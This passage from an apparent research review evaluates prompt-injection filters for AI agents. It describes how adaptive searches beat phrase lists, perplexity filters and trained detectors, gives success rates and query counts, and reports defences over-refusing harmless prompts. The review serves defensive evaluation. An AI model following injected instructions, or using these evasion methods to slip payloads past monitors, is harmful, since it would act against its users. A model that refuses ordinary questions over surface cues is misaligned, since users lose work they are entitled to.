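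The filter looks for 3,963 indicators, which were made by collecting phrases from earlier research and known attacks, then substituting alternative words. It searches for all of them in a single pass, so the time it takes grows with the length of the text. The pages it searched came from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and two search engines for internet-connected machines supplied further examples.

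The search produced 31,206 matches, and Khodayari and colleagues confirmed 15,387 of them as injections after a partly manual review. Almost all the matches from the two search engines were real injections. In the web archive, only 12,075 of 27,860 (43%) were, and the false matches included tutorials, source code and news stories about prompt injection. This suggests how a phrase filter would perform on the open web if nobody checked its matches.

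Many of the injections told AI systems to produce rubbish, asked them not to reuse the site's content, or tried to expose bots. About 1,500 tried to promote a product, page or person, and only 13 tried to extract confidential data. Fifty-four templates accounted for 95% of the injections. About two-thirds of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier already contained an injection then. A phrase list would work well on such text because the wording changes slowly and many sites copy it.

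Models rarely followed these injections. In 5,200 trials, Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of them, and the models followed the planted instruction 81 times (1.6%). The rate was highest, at 8%, for small models reading plain text. Another 13% of all trials ended in errors, mostly because the page was too long for the model.

Khodayari and colleagues also found that 99% of the injections tried to replace the model's current task, and suggested that defenders look for this first. But their search used phrases typical of such attempts, so it was bound to find them. It could not count instructions that were implied, disguised, written in other languages, phrased in unfamiliar ways or contained in images. It also missed text that a site shows only to AI agents, and much of the content behind logins. The count of 15,387 is therefore a minimum, and is little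 help in estimating how common subtler injections are.

### Fifty business documents

Munirathinam first published *Beyond Pattern Matching* in April 2026 and added a small test of paraphrased attacks in a revision that July. A program generated 50 documents from templates (emails, meeting notes, wiki pages, incident reports and specifications). Thirty contained an injection in the same businesslike tone as the surrounding text, and the other 20 were clean.

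Munirathinam turned off the filter's trained detector, which left prompt-shield's regular expressions and two other detectors. One compares text with known attack phrases, allowing for synonyms and extra words, and the other detects abrupt changes in writing style. Together, they caught 22 of the 30 attacks (73%) and flagged 2 of the 20 clean documents (10%).

The filter caught all six attempts to steal data, all six to change the model's role and all six to misuse a tool. It caught three of the six attempts to override instructions and one of the six that asked for the system prompt. Override attacks are usually among the easiest for patterns to catch, so the three misses show how much the filter depends on the usual wording of these attacks.

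On its own, the style detector caught none of the attacks and flagged two clean documents, both wiki pages that switched between lists and prose. The full filter's 22 detections therefore came from the regular expressions and the phrase comparison, but Munirathinam does not say how many each contributed. The two wiki pages were probably the same clean documents that the full filter flagged. If so, removing the style detector would have eliminated the false alarms without letting more attacks through.

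The sample is too small for precise conclusions. A 95% confidence interval for the share of attacks caught runs from about 56% to 86%, and for the false-positive rate from about 3% to 30%. These ranges are probably too narrow, because the 30 attacks came from only eight templates. Munirathinam wrote both the filter and the test. The attacks were paraphrased, but no search had revised them in response to the filter.

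### Why most alarms can be false

A filter's usefulness depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose a filter catches 73% of attacks and flags 10% of harmless documents, and an agent reads 100,000 documents, of which one in 1,000 is poisoned. The filter catches about 73 of the 100 poisoned documents, but it also flags 9,990 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 73 of its 10,063 alarms are real, or about 0.7%.

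In general, if π is the share of documents that are poisoned, *r* the share of poisoned documents that the filter catches and *f* its false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

*r*π / (*r*π + *f*(1 − π)).

The table applies this to published results, again assuming one poisoned document in 1,000. The rates come from different test sets, so they can't be used to rank the detectors.

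| Detector | Attacks caught | False-positive rate | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munirathinam's combined filter | 73.3% | 10.0% | 0.7% |
| ProtectAI's detector | 88.8% | 7.0% | 1.3% |
| Prompt-Guard-86M | 90.0% | 69.0% | 0.1% |
| Corll's character-based detector | 96.0% | 11.2% | 0.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2, smallest version | 44.4% | 5.1% | 0.9% |

Catching more attacks would barely raise the share of the combined filter's alarms that are real. Even if it caught every attack, that share would be only 1%. For half of its alarms to be real at its present detection rate, the filter could flag no more than about one in 1,360 harmless documents. Confirming a rate that low would take a test of around 4,000 harmless documents with no false alarms.

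Attacks may also be much rarer than one in 1,000. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed injections on about eight pages per million in the web archive. At that rate, roughly one in 17,000 of the combined filter's alarms would be real. But their count is a minimum, and an agent does not read pages at random. An attacker can plant text where a targeted agent is likely to find it.

The effect of false alarms depends on what the filter does with the text it flags. If it blocks the text, a tenth of harmless tool responses never reach the agent. A task that needs ten responses would lose at least one about 65% of the time, assuming the errors are independent. If the filter only raises an alarm, somebody has to review about 137 alarms to find one attack. If it sends the text to a slower and more accurate detector, that detector would have to examine only about a tenth of the documents, but the 27 poisoned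 ones that the first filter missed would never reach it.

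## Measured success of adaptive attacks against filters

Most studies of adaptive attacks on filters test perplexity filters and trained detectors. There seems to be no published test of an automated search against a plain list of phrases or regular expressions, so the evidence on the simplest filters is indirect.

### Phrase lists and regular expressions

Crawford and McClure (2026) ran the closest test in *Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks Against Software Reverse Engineering*. They attacked agents that analyse executable programs, hiding a payload in each program to make the agent misreport what the program does. A genetic algorithm, which breeds candidate texts and keeps those that make the false report more probable, produced payloads for 20 programs. All 20 worked against an agent running Qwen3-8B, and 13 worked against one running the larger OSS-120B.

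Crawford and McClure then tried a regular expression that looks for a formatting feature of these payloads. After they made a small edit to each payload by hand, the expression missed all 20. The edit also weakened the attack, since only 8 payloads still worked on Qwen3-8B and 10 on OSS-120B. The test shows that a small manual edit was enough to get past one expression, but it is weaker evidence of how an automated search would fare against a long list of them.

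The search was run directly against a trained classifier that read the same code as the agent. It rewarded payloads both for looking harmless to the classifier and for fooling the agent, and it found payloads that did both for 13 of the 20 programs. Even before this search, the classifier had flagged only 15 of the 24 pieces of code that contained the original payloads.

Munirathinam ran a similar test on one of prompt-shield's detectors, which compares text with known attack phrases using a public table of substitutions. The detector caught 19 of 20 attacks, but none of 20 written with knowledge of the table. These detection rates don't show how many of the adapted attacks would still have worked on an agent. Munirathinam concludes that the detector should not be used alone against an attacker who knows the table, and expects prompt-shield's other layers to catch some of what it misses.

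Both tests suggest that a pattern filter does badly once the attacker knows the patterns, but neither shows how many attempts a search would need without that knowledge.

### Perplexity filters

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested perplexity filtering more directly in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, as one of eight defences. They used 100 cases from InjecAgent and agents built on two small models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B. Their attacker had the weights of both the agent and the defence, and used GCG and related methods to optimise a string placed next to the attacker's instruction. The adapted attack succeeded in more than half of the cases against every defence. Without the optimised string, the instruction succeeded in 56% of cases on the undefended Vicuna agent and 9% on the undefended Llama agent.

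The perplexity filter flagged 65% of the payloads containing ordinary GCG strings, and the attack succeeded in 24% of cases on Vicuna and 22% on Llama. When the researchers switched to a method that favours readable strings, the filter flagged 1%, and success rose to 76% on Vicuna and 61% on Llama. They had set the threshold high enough to let through every original, unoptimised payload. A stricter filter might have caught more attacks but also raised more false alarms.

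TIP's attacker model writes readable text from the start. The table shows the success rates that Shen and colleagues measured on Qwen2.5-7B with each of four defences. Each cell gives the percentage for fixed payloads first, then for TIP.

| Defence | Product search | Weather | Travel booking | Shipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0 → 100.0 | 45.0 → 100.0 | 10.2 → 100.0 | 0.0 → 95.0 |
| Perplexity filter | 28.0 → 100.0 | 65.0 → 100.0 | 7.5 → 94.0 | 1.2 → 93.0 |
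| Trained detector | 17.0 → 90.0 | 23.0 → 96.7 | 0.0 → 97.8 | 0.0 → 68.2 |
| Warning in the prompt | 10.0 → 100.0 | 37.0 → 92.0 | 0.0 → 61.0 | 0.0 → 95.9 |
| Sandwich | 5.0 → 100.0 | 15.0 → 93.0 | 8.8 → 36.0 | 0.0 → 49.0 |

The perplexity filter barely affected TIP, which succeeded 93% to 100% of the time here and at least 86% of the time on the three other models. The searches were short, taking 40 to 440 agent runs.

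The fixed payloads for the product and weather tools succeeded more often with the perplexity filter than without it. A filter can only remove text, so it can't have caused this. If each figure comes from about 100 tests, chance would produce a gap as large as the one between 45% and 65% well under 1% of the time. On Llama3.3-70B, the success rate of the fixed payloads for the booking tool rose from 0% without the filter to 98% with it. Something else probably differed between the runs, such as the prompts or the user requests. Gaps of 10 or 20 points between rows of this table are therefore weak evidence about the defences, though the gap between fixed payloads and TIP is usually much larger.

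### Trained detectors

To get past a trained detector, a search has to satisfy two models at once. Zhan, Fang and colleagues wrote this as a combined loss,

L = α L(attack) + (1 − α) L(detection),

where the first term is low when the agent is likely to start the attacker's action, the second is low when the detector is likely to call the text harmless, and α sets the balance between them. ProtectAI's detector splits text into tokens differently from the agents, so in that case the search worked on the two terms in alternate steps. The detector had flagged 61% of the original payloads. It flagged 1% of the ones adapted to the Vicuna agent and 10% of those adapted to the Llama agent.

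TIP did this without access to any weights. With a trained detector in place, it succeeded 68.2% to 97.8% of the time on Qwen2.5-7B and 60% to 100% of the time on the other models. The first payload TIP tested on the booking tool was good enough, while the shipping tool took 128 payloads and still gave the lowest success rate of the four tools.

#### An attacker who sees only successes

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, give their attacker much less information. The attacker can plant text in a place the agent will read, such as a hotel review, and learns only how many times the text worked. It never sees the agent's replies and doesn't know which defence is running, if any. AutoDojo first scores a set of payloads from existing attacks, then repeats these steps for six rounds:

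1. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reads a ranked list of the five best payloads so far with their success counts. It reasons about why they did well or badly and what kind of defence may be active.
2. The same model writes one new payload, usually by revising a payload on the list or combining two.
3. The program plants the new payload, runs the agent on every user request that leads it to that text, counts the successes, and adds the payload to the list.

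Like TIP, AutoDojo scores each payload over many user requests, which makes up for some of the missing information.

Ma and colleagues ran AutoDojo on 389 cases from AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel settings. They left out the office tasks because the agents completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's in more than half of those cases. The table compares the success rates, in per cent, of AgentDojo's standard prewritten payload (first number) and the best new payload AutoDojo generated (second number). PIGuard is a trained detector designed to reduce false alarms. DataFilter is a language model that reads the user's request and the tool response and returns a copy of the response without any injected instructions.

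| Filter | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6 → 52.4 | 6.9 → 8.7 | 50.4 → 34.7 | 22.6 → 16.5 | 0.3 → 1.8 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 54.2 → 49.4 | 3.6 → 5.1 | 41.9 → 30.1 | 21.3 → 16.5 | 0.0 → 1.0 |
| PIGuard | 0.0 → 28.0 | 0.0 → 5.1 | 0.0 → 4.6 | 0.0 → 10.5 | 0.0 → 0.8 |
| ProtectAI | 7.2 → 15.4 | 3.1 → 2.8 | 4.6 → 6.4 | 4.6 → 7.2 | 2.8 → 1.3 |
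| DataFilter | 12.6 → 33.4 | 0.8 → 4.6 | 14.4 → 26.5 | 2.3 → 14.7 | 0.0 → 1.5 |

PIGuard stopped every static attack on all five models, but AutoDojo's adaptive search got past it in 28.0% of cases on GPT-4o-mini, compared with 52.4% when the agent had no defense. The filter helped more on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where it cut AutoDojo's success rate from 34.7% to 4.6%. Claude Haiku 4.5 had little need for a filter, since neither the static attacks nor AutoDojo succeeded more than 2% of the time without one.

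The success rates behind these averages also varied widely between settings. With PIGuard protecting GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo succeeded in 56.3% of the banking cases but only 15.2% of the Slack cases and 8.6% of the travel cases. Ma and colleagues found that success depends partly on how much the user's request leaves open.

In several cells, AutoDojo did worse than the static payload because the benchmark requires it to return a payload it has written itself, even if one of the starting payloads scored higher. A real attacker would use whichever worked better, so the higher number in each cell is the better guide to the minimum success rate an attacker could achieve.

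A defence's own adaptive tests can give very different results from someone else's, as they did for DataFilter. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) reported that handwritten attacks aimed at the filter succeeded less than 1% of the time on AgentDojo. AutoDojo's attacks succeeded 33.4% of the time on GPT-4o-mini, without any information that DataFilter was in use.

The pattern also held on a second benchmark, AgentDyn, which has more open-ended tasks in coding, shopping and everyday life. On GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo raised the attack success rate from 6.6% to 14.8% with PIGuard and from 8.2% to 19.1% with ProtectAI's detector. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a stronger target, was harder to attack. On AgentDojo with PIGuard in place, AutoDojo succeeded in 8.2% of cases against that model, while the static payload never succeeded.

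#### An attacker who knows the defence

In a study presented at USENIX Security 2026, Nasr and colleagues asked whether a determined attacker could break a defence at all, regardless of the resources needed. They assumed that the attacker knows how the defence works and has a large amount of computing power. For each of 12 published defences, they chose the attack they thought most likely to succeed, then checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure none had merely exploited the scoring.

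Four of the 12 defences were filters: ProtectAI's detector, Prompt Guard, PIGuard and Google's proprietary Model Armor. Nasr and colleagues attacked them with an evolutionary search on 80 AgentDojo scenarios from the Slack, travel and office settings. At each step, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote eight new payloads based on a selection of earlier attempts. For these attempts, it received the agent's resulting actions, a score from 1 to 10 from another model, the detector's confidence, and whether the detector had flagged the text. The search could use up to 800 queries per scenario. The table again gives the static success rate, then the adaptive one, in per cent.

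| Filter | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Llama-3.3-70B | Meta-SecAlign-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 → 100 | 0 → 75 | 35 → 100 | 5 → 96 |
| ProtectAI | 15 → 90 | 0 → 81 | 31 → 94 | 6 → 94 |
| Prompt Guard | 26 → 94 | 0 → 75 | 35 → 99 | 4 → 95 |
| Model Armor | 28 → 90 | 0 → 56 | 33 → 82 | 4 → 82 |
| PIGuard | 0 → 71 | 0 → 49 | 1 → 61 | 0 → 64 |

PIGuard held up best, but the search still beat it in about half to nearly three-quarters of the scenarios. The other filters made a modest difference at most. ProtectAI's detector appears to have made GPT-5 Mini easier to attack, but the detector's results exclude attacker goals that it made impossible by deleting the data the attacker wanted.

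The filters slowed the search, but the number of queries needed was still small for an automated attack. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search needed 13 queries with no filter, 21 or 22 with Prompt Guard or Model Armor, 30 with ProtectAI's detector and 46 with PIGuard.

Knowing how the defence works helped the attack most against MELON, which runs the agent a second time with a different request and raises an alarm if it makes the same tool calls, since those calls probably came from the tool response. MELON is therefore not a text filter in the usual sense. On Llama-3.3-70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time with no explicit knowledge of MELON and 95% of the time with a description of how it works.

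The remaining defences did no better. Meta-SecAlign let through 2% of AgentDojo's static attacks but 96% of adaptive ones. StruQ, which also trains the model to resist injections, failed in every case tested. Against these training-based defences, Nasr and colleagues mostly used an attacker model trained with reinforcement learning and given the methods section of each defence's paper.

The study also included a public contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it read their payloads, but did not know whether a defence was running. At least one contestant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both the contestants and the automated search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the contestants, because many people tried each scenario independently and the search ran once.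 The search did roughly as well as a skilled individual. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

### What the filters cost

ProtectAI's detector and PIGuard, the two filters that stopped the most static attacks, also blocked the most legitimate work. Ma and colleagues ran each filter on every sentence of a tool response and deleted the sentences it flagged. With no attack present, this lowered the share of user tasks the agents completed by 19 to 44 percentage points, depending on the model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed 89.5% of its tasks with no filter and 45.6% with PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues found a similar drop on Gemini 2.5 Pro, where utility fell from 74% to 39% with either filter.

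Prompt Guard barely reduced utility in either study, but it stopped almost no attacks. Model Armor fell in between, at 59% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. DataFilter had the best trade-off between utility and security in AutoDojo's tests, lowering utility by at most about 5 points and cutting the adaptive success rate by about a third on GPT-4o-mini. The reduction was smaller on the two other models where AutoDojo's attacks succeeded with any regularity.

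Filtering interfered more with user tasks on AgentDyn. With ProtectAI's detector, the two models tested each completed only 1 of 60 user tasks, compared with 28 and 22 without a filter. AutoDojo's attacks still succeeded in 19.1% of cases against one of these models with the detector in place.

These side effects make the attack success rates harder to interpret. An agent that has lost half a document may fail at the attacker's task for the same reason it fails at the user's. PIGuard's resistance might also shrink if its owner raised the threshold until false alarms were tolerable. Nasr and colleagues raise this possibility, but neither they nor Ma and colleagues tested the filters at a matched false-positive rate.

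### Prompt-level defences under the same searches

Shen and colleagues measured TIP's lowest success rates on Qwen2.5-7B against a prompt-level defence rather than a filter. The sandwich defence, which repeats the user's request after the tool response, held TIP to 36% on the booking tool after a search of 121 payloads, and to 49% on the shipping tool after 89. Both tools involve data theft, and the repeated request may return the agent to its original task before it finishes all the steps of the theft. The defence did little against the two fraud tools.

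Shen and colleagues say TIP keeps more than 50% of its effectiveness under defence. That is fair as an average, but its success rate falls below 50% in 7 of the 64 combinations of defence, tool and model. All seven involve either the sandwich defence or a warning in the prompt to ignore outside instructions. The lowest rate is 15.5%, for the warning on Llama3.1-8B with the shipping tool.

Other studies found the sandwich defence much weaker. Before adapting their attack, Zhan, Fang and colleagues rated it the best of the prompt-level defences on Vicuna. Their adapted attack then beat it in over half of cases. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, it let through 95% to 100% of attacks on three models and 69% on GPT-5 Mini. One likely reason is that TIP needs a single payload that works for many user requests, while Nasr and colleagues searched for a new payload in each scenario.

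AutoDojo tested two related defences. One adds a reminder before every tool response. The other, spotlighting, puts delimiters around each response and tells the agent not to follow instructions inside them. On GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo's attacks succeeded 40.4% of the time with the reminder, 46.8% with spotlighting and 52.4% with neither. The reminder barely affected utility on any model, but spotlighting lowered it by up to 14 points.

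### How much searching it takes

Ma and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini to compare AutoDojo with four earlier adaptive attacks: AgentVigil, RL-Hammer, PISmith and TopicAttack (another method in which a language model writes the payloads). Each could use as many agent runs as AutoDojo does in six rounds. With no defence, AutoDojo succeeded 52.4% of the time, compared with 23.1% for the best of the other four. With DataFilter the figures were 33.4% and 5.7%, and with PIGuard they were 28.0% and 18.1%.

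An equal budget is very small for a method that trains an attacker model. If every round runs all 389 cases once, six rounds come to 2,334 agent runs. PISmith's published schedule for AgentDojo uses 44,800 runs (7 attacker goals × 40 user tasks × 10 passes through the data × 16 payloads each time), about 19 times as many. Many of the 2,334 runs would also be wasted on groups of payloads that all fail. If 1% of PISmith's early payloads work, those runs would provide only about 22 useful groups.

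With no defence in place, AgentDojo's prewritten payload, which involved no search, succeeded 58.6% of the time, far more often than any of the four earlier methods at this budget. When Ma and colleagues trained RL-Hammer and PISmith on their full published schedules, both improved against nearly every defence, PISmith by a wide margin. AutoDojo still had the highest success rate against eight of the ten defences, but it had other advantages. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote its payloads, while the trained attackers had 4 and 8 billion parameters, and AutoDojo's starting list included payloads made by TopicAttack and RL-Hammer.

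Extra rounds raised AutoDojo's success rate only slightly. Against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, the rate was 26.0% after two rounds, 28.0% after six and 30.8% after twelve. Most of the gain after the sixth round came from the travel tasks.

AutoDojo's success rate fell by 4.6 points to 23.4% when the attacker model could also see why each payload had failed and how PIGuard had scored it. Ma and colleagues explain that the model concentrated on passing the filter and wrote payloads that the agent ignored. They may be right, but a gap of this size between two single runs of 389 cases could easily be chance. Nasr and colleagues gave their attacker the same kind of information and reached far higher rates, although they also allowed it many more attempts.

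In a larger experiment, *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested a trained filter, BrowseSafe-Guard, on an agent that reads web pages, using Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and 1,024 tasks. The filter replaces any page it flags with a notice and lets the agent continue. It blocked 94.53% of the original poisoned pages. With the filter in place, the attack success rate was 69.63% after 16 attempts and 84.18% when the attacker could revise each attack up to 64 times. Without the filter, the rate with up to 64 revisions was 93.55%.

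Repeated attempts account for much of this. If a filter blocks 94.53% of pages and each attempt has the same independent chance of passing, at least one page gets through within 16 attempts about 59% of the time (1 − 0.9453¹⁶) and within 64 attempts about 97% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and a page that passes the filter must still get the agent to follow its instructions. But a high block rate per page offers little protection against an attacker who can try dozens of times and see which attempts worked.

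### Why these rates can't be ranked

The studies disagree about which filter best resists adaptive attacks. Nasr and colleagues found PIGuard more resistant than ProtectAI's detector on all four of their models. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search beat PIGuard in 71% of scenarios and ProtectAI's detector in 90%. In AutoDojo's tests on GPT-4o-mini, ProtectAI's detector was more resistant, with an attack success rate of 15.4% compared with 28.0% for PIGuard. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, PIGuard was more resistant, at 4.6% compared with 6.4%.

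The reported success rates differ partly because the studies count success differently. Nasr and colleagues count a scenario as broken if any payload works within 800 queries. AutoDojo and TIP each settle on one payload and measure how often it works across many user requests. Counting any success among many attempts gives a higher rate than measuring a single payload, even when the filter and the attacker are the same.

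The attackers also had different information. Zhan, Fang and colleagues gave theirs the weights of the agent and the detector, Nasr and colleagues gave theirs the detector's confidence, and AutoDojo's attacker had only a count of successes. The tasks differed too. AutoDojo did best against PIGuard on AgentDojo's banking tasks, which Nasr and colleagues left out because they considered them less realistic. Nasr and colleagues also warn against comparing the 12 defences in their own study with each other, because they tested many of them on different benchmarks.

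The undefended baseline can also mislead when it uses a different attack. Zhan, Fang and colleagues report that their adapted attacks on defended agents succeeded more often than the original attacks on undefended ones. The original attacks involved no optimisation, so this doesn't mean that the defences made the agents weaker. The useful comparison is between the same search with and without the filter, which Nasr and colleagues, AutoDojo and *BrowseSafe++* all provide. By that measure, PIGuard had a similar effect on two models with very different success rates. It lowered the rate by 29 points to 71% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and by 30 points to 4.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

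## Why filters on surface form are weak against a search

A filter can block every attack in a test and still let through a payload that works. When Ma and colleagues ran AutoDojo on AgentDojo's tasks, PIGuard stopped all the static attacks but did not stop the search. An attacker needs to find only one payload that works, and a test on known attacks is weak evidence about which other texts a filter will pass.

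### The region a filter passes

The set of texts a filter blocks differs from the set that gets the agent to do what the attacker wants. The attacker needs one text that gets the agent to do this and that the filter doesn't block.

Let D(*a*) be 0 if the filter passes the planted text *a* and 1 if it blocks it. The attacker then looks for the *a* that maximises

P(*y* | C(*f*, *a*)), subject to D(*a*) = 0.

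A filter adds a constraint to the single-task objective, which can lower the attacker's maximum success rate but never raise it. If the best payload works 90% of the time and the filter blocks it, the attacker has to settle for the best one that passes, which might work 70% of the time. The filter removes the threat only if no text that passes has a worthwhile chance of working. A second filter leaves fewer texts that pass, but the attacker still needs only one that works. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still succeeded when they combined several filters.

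If a filter blocks 990 of 1,000 known attacks, the 99% block rate describes only that collection, and an attacker can use other texts. A search drops the texts that fail and revises the ones that get further, so it moves toward texts that pass the filter, which the test barely sampled. Nasr and colleagues add that public collections are small and that developers often use similar examples to design their defences. They found that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

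Old attacks are also a poor sample because people found them on other targets. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, replayed 62 successful attacks on three models. The attacks worked in 67.2% of trials on the model they were found on, but in only 11.8% on the other two. Attacks found on GPT-5.4 succeeded in 26 of 36 trials on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while those found on Gemini succeeded in 6 of 114 on GPT-5.4. These models had no filters or tools, so the experiment shows only how badly attacks can transfer between models. Still, when a collection of old attacks has a low success rate, the defence may have little to do with it.

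A failed search doesn't prove that the region it searched contains no successful inputs. Jain and colleagues pooled the results of three attacker models and got 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best single attacker found, using three times as many runs.

#### A filter that can empty the region

In one situation, a simple text match can prevent the attacker from getting anything. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets in a chatbot's system prompt and ran an evolutionary search for messages that would reveal them. This was direct injection, since the attacker typed the messages. The search sent ten messages per round and scored each reply from 0 to 1, with 0.3 points for each secret revealed.

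One defence screened incoming messages with regular expressions and then with a language model. It held the search below 0.9 for 38 rounds and failed in the 39th, after fewer than 400 messages. Another defence checked the chatbot's replies and blocked any that contained text from the system prompt. With this defence, the chatbot leaked nothing in three runs of 5,000 messages each. Deep and colleagues explain that there are unlimited ways to ask for a secret, but the secrets are a short, known list.

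The explanation is sound, but the count of zero leaks is weaker evidence than it looks. The scoring used the same kind of exact matching as the filter, so a reply that gave away a secret in altered form could have passed the filter without counting as a leak. Also, six of the seven authors work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing. Exact matching can stop a known password from being repeated word for word, but it is poorly suited to injected instructions because they have no fixed form.

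### How many tries a search needs

Suppose that 1% of an attacker's candidates pass a filter and that 10% of those work. Each candidate then has a 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001 chance of success, so if the tries are independent, the attacker needs an average of 1,000 to succeed once. If feedback raises the pass rate to 50%, the chance per try rises to 0.05 and the average falls to 20. Without a filter, it would be 10. The filter therefore multiplies the expected number of tries by 100 before the search adapts, but only by 2 afterwards.

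This example assumes that texts that pass the filter are as persuasive to the agent as before. If the share of them that works fell from 10% to 1%, the search would take 200 tries. If it fell below 0.2%, feedback would make the search slower. Something similar may have happened when Ma and colleagues gave AutoDojo's attacker model PIGuard's scores and the attacker's success rate fell slightly.

The chance of at least one success in *n* independent tries is

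1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ,

where *p* is the chance of success on each try. The table applies this to the example.

| Tries | 1% pass (*p* = 0.001) | 50% pass (*p* = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0% | 64.2% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 99.4% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 95.0% | over 99.9% |

The same formula shows why short tests mislead. If *n* tries produce no success, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. A filter that survives 250 attacks might still fail as often as once in every 83. Deep and colleagues found that none of their defended chatbots had reached a score of 0.9 after 250 messages, but every one without the output filter or a combination of defences eventually did. Scores stayed near zero for a long time and then jumped in a single round. The sandwich defence, which in this study placed security rules at both ends of the prompt, lasted until round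 277.

#### When tries are not independent

Real attempts are not independent, partly because some targets are much easier than others. When Hofer and colleagues tested GPT-5, universal payloads from TAP succeeded 4.7% of the time and single-task payloads 4.5%. Each pair of a user task and an attacker goal had 24 tests. If the tests had been independent, both kinds of payload would have succeeded at least once on about two-thirds of the pairs. But universal payloads did so on only 30% and single-task payloads on about 14%, because successes clustered on a few vulnerable pairs.

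A search that improves as it goes has a better chance on its fifteenth try than on its first. Jain and colleagues measured this with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each acting as both attacker and target. In 21 scenarios, the attacker planted text in material such as an email or a support ticket and had up to 15 rounds to make the target break a rule. In the first round, attacks succeeded 0% of the time on Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1% on Gemini. Within 15 rounds, the rates were 7.9% on Opus, 9.5% on GPT-5.4 and 16.8% on Gemini.

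That rise doesn't prove that the attackers learned anything, since a constant 1% chance per round would give about 14% over 15 rounds. A separate experiment gives better evidence. Attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the target's replies succeeded in 13 of 36 runs, while attackers without this history succeeded in none of 36, although they also had 15 tries. The second group may have kept repeating themselves because they couldn't see their earlier texts, so the experiment doesn't show how much the target's replies helped and how much it helped just to remember what had already failed.

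### The cues that defences learn

A search gets past a filter more easily if the filter's verdict depends on a few features that a payload can work without. A pattern list depends on such features by design. A trained detector could in principle learn to recognise an attacker's intent, but training favours any feature that separates attacks from harmless examples. If most attacks in the training data contain certain words, a detector can score well by learning those words.

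In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (January 2026), Li, Yu and colleagues looked for such shortcuts by giving defended systems only harmless text. They tested five detectors and versions of Llama 3 and Mistral trained with StruQ or SecAlign, two methods for making models resist injections. They examined the effects of position, trigger words and topic.

#### Position

Li and colleagues put two unrelated exam questions in one prompt, asked for both answers, and counted a refusal whenever they couldn't extract a valid answer. The table gives refusal rates on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

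| Model | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, original | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral, original | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

The Mistral results are better evidence than the Llama results that the models had learned to treat later text as untrusted. The Llama prompt template put the second question in a separate input section, where StruQ and SecAlign teach a model not to follow instructions, so some of those refusals may be the intended behaviour. The Mistral template had no such section, and the gap was still 60 to 89 points.

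#### Trigger words

Li and colleagues tested the detectors on 113 harmless prompts that each contained three words common in attacks, then removed those words and tested the prompts again. The table shows how often each detector wrongly flagged harmless text.

| Detector | Ordinary prompts | Prompts with trigger words | Same prompts, words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
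| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

Li and colleagues say that a single trigger word can raise false refusals by up to 50%. That figure seems to come from Lakera Guard's rise from 9.1% to 58.5%, which compares two different sets of prompts, and each prompt in the second set has three trigger words. Removing the words is a fairer test because the rest of the prompt stays the same. This lowered ProtectAI's false refusal rate by 30 points but Lakera Guard's by only 11, so something else about these prompts must have set off Lakera Guard. The deepset detector flagged almost everything, so the words made little difference to it.

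#### Topic

The evidence that unfamiliar topics weaken these defences is the weakest. Li and colleagues argue that defences trained on attacks and instructions do worse on unfamiliar subjects. They report that Mistral's average accuracy on three academic tests fell from 23.3% to 12.1% with StruQ and to 10.1% with SecAlign. They describe these as results for questions asked one at a time, but the two lower figures match the averages from the two-question prompts, as does the figure for Llama 3 with SecAlign. If the matching figures come from the same runs, the drop could be due to position instead of topic.

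Accuracy on the first of two questions avoids most of this problem. On MMLU, Mistral's accuracy on that question fell from 45.5% to about 30% under either defence, and Llama 3's fell from 68% to between 55% and 60%. The defences made the models worse at answering ordinary questions, but an unfamiliar topic is only one of many possible reasons.

The study measured false alarms and found that some defences react to words or position when no attack is present. It did not measure missed attacks, but it is reasonable to infer that an attack without those cues would get through, and the adaptive searches support this inference. Nasr and colleagues noticed that many payloads that beat the detectors were not obviously harmful and showed no clear sign of trying to override the user. They concluded that a detector couldn't flag such text without raising many more false alarms.

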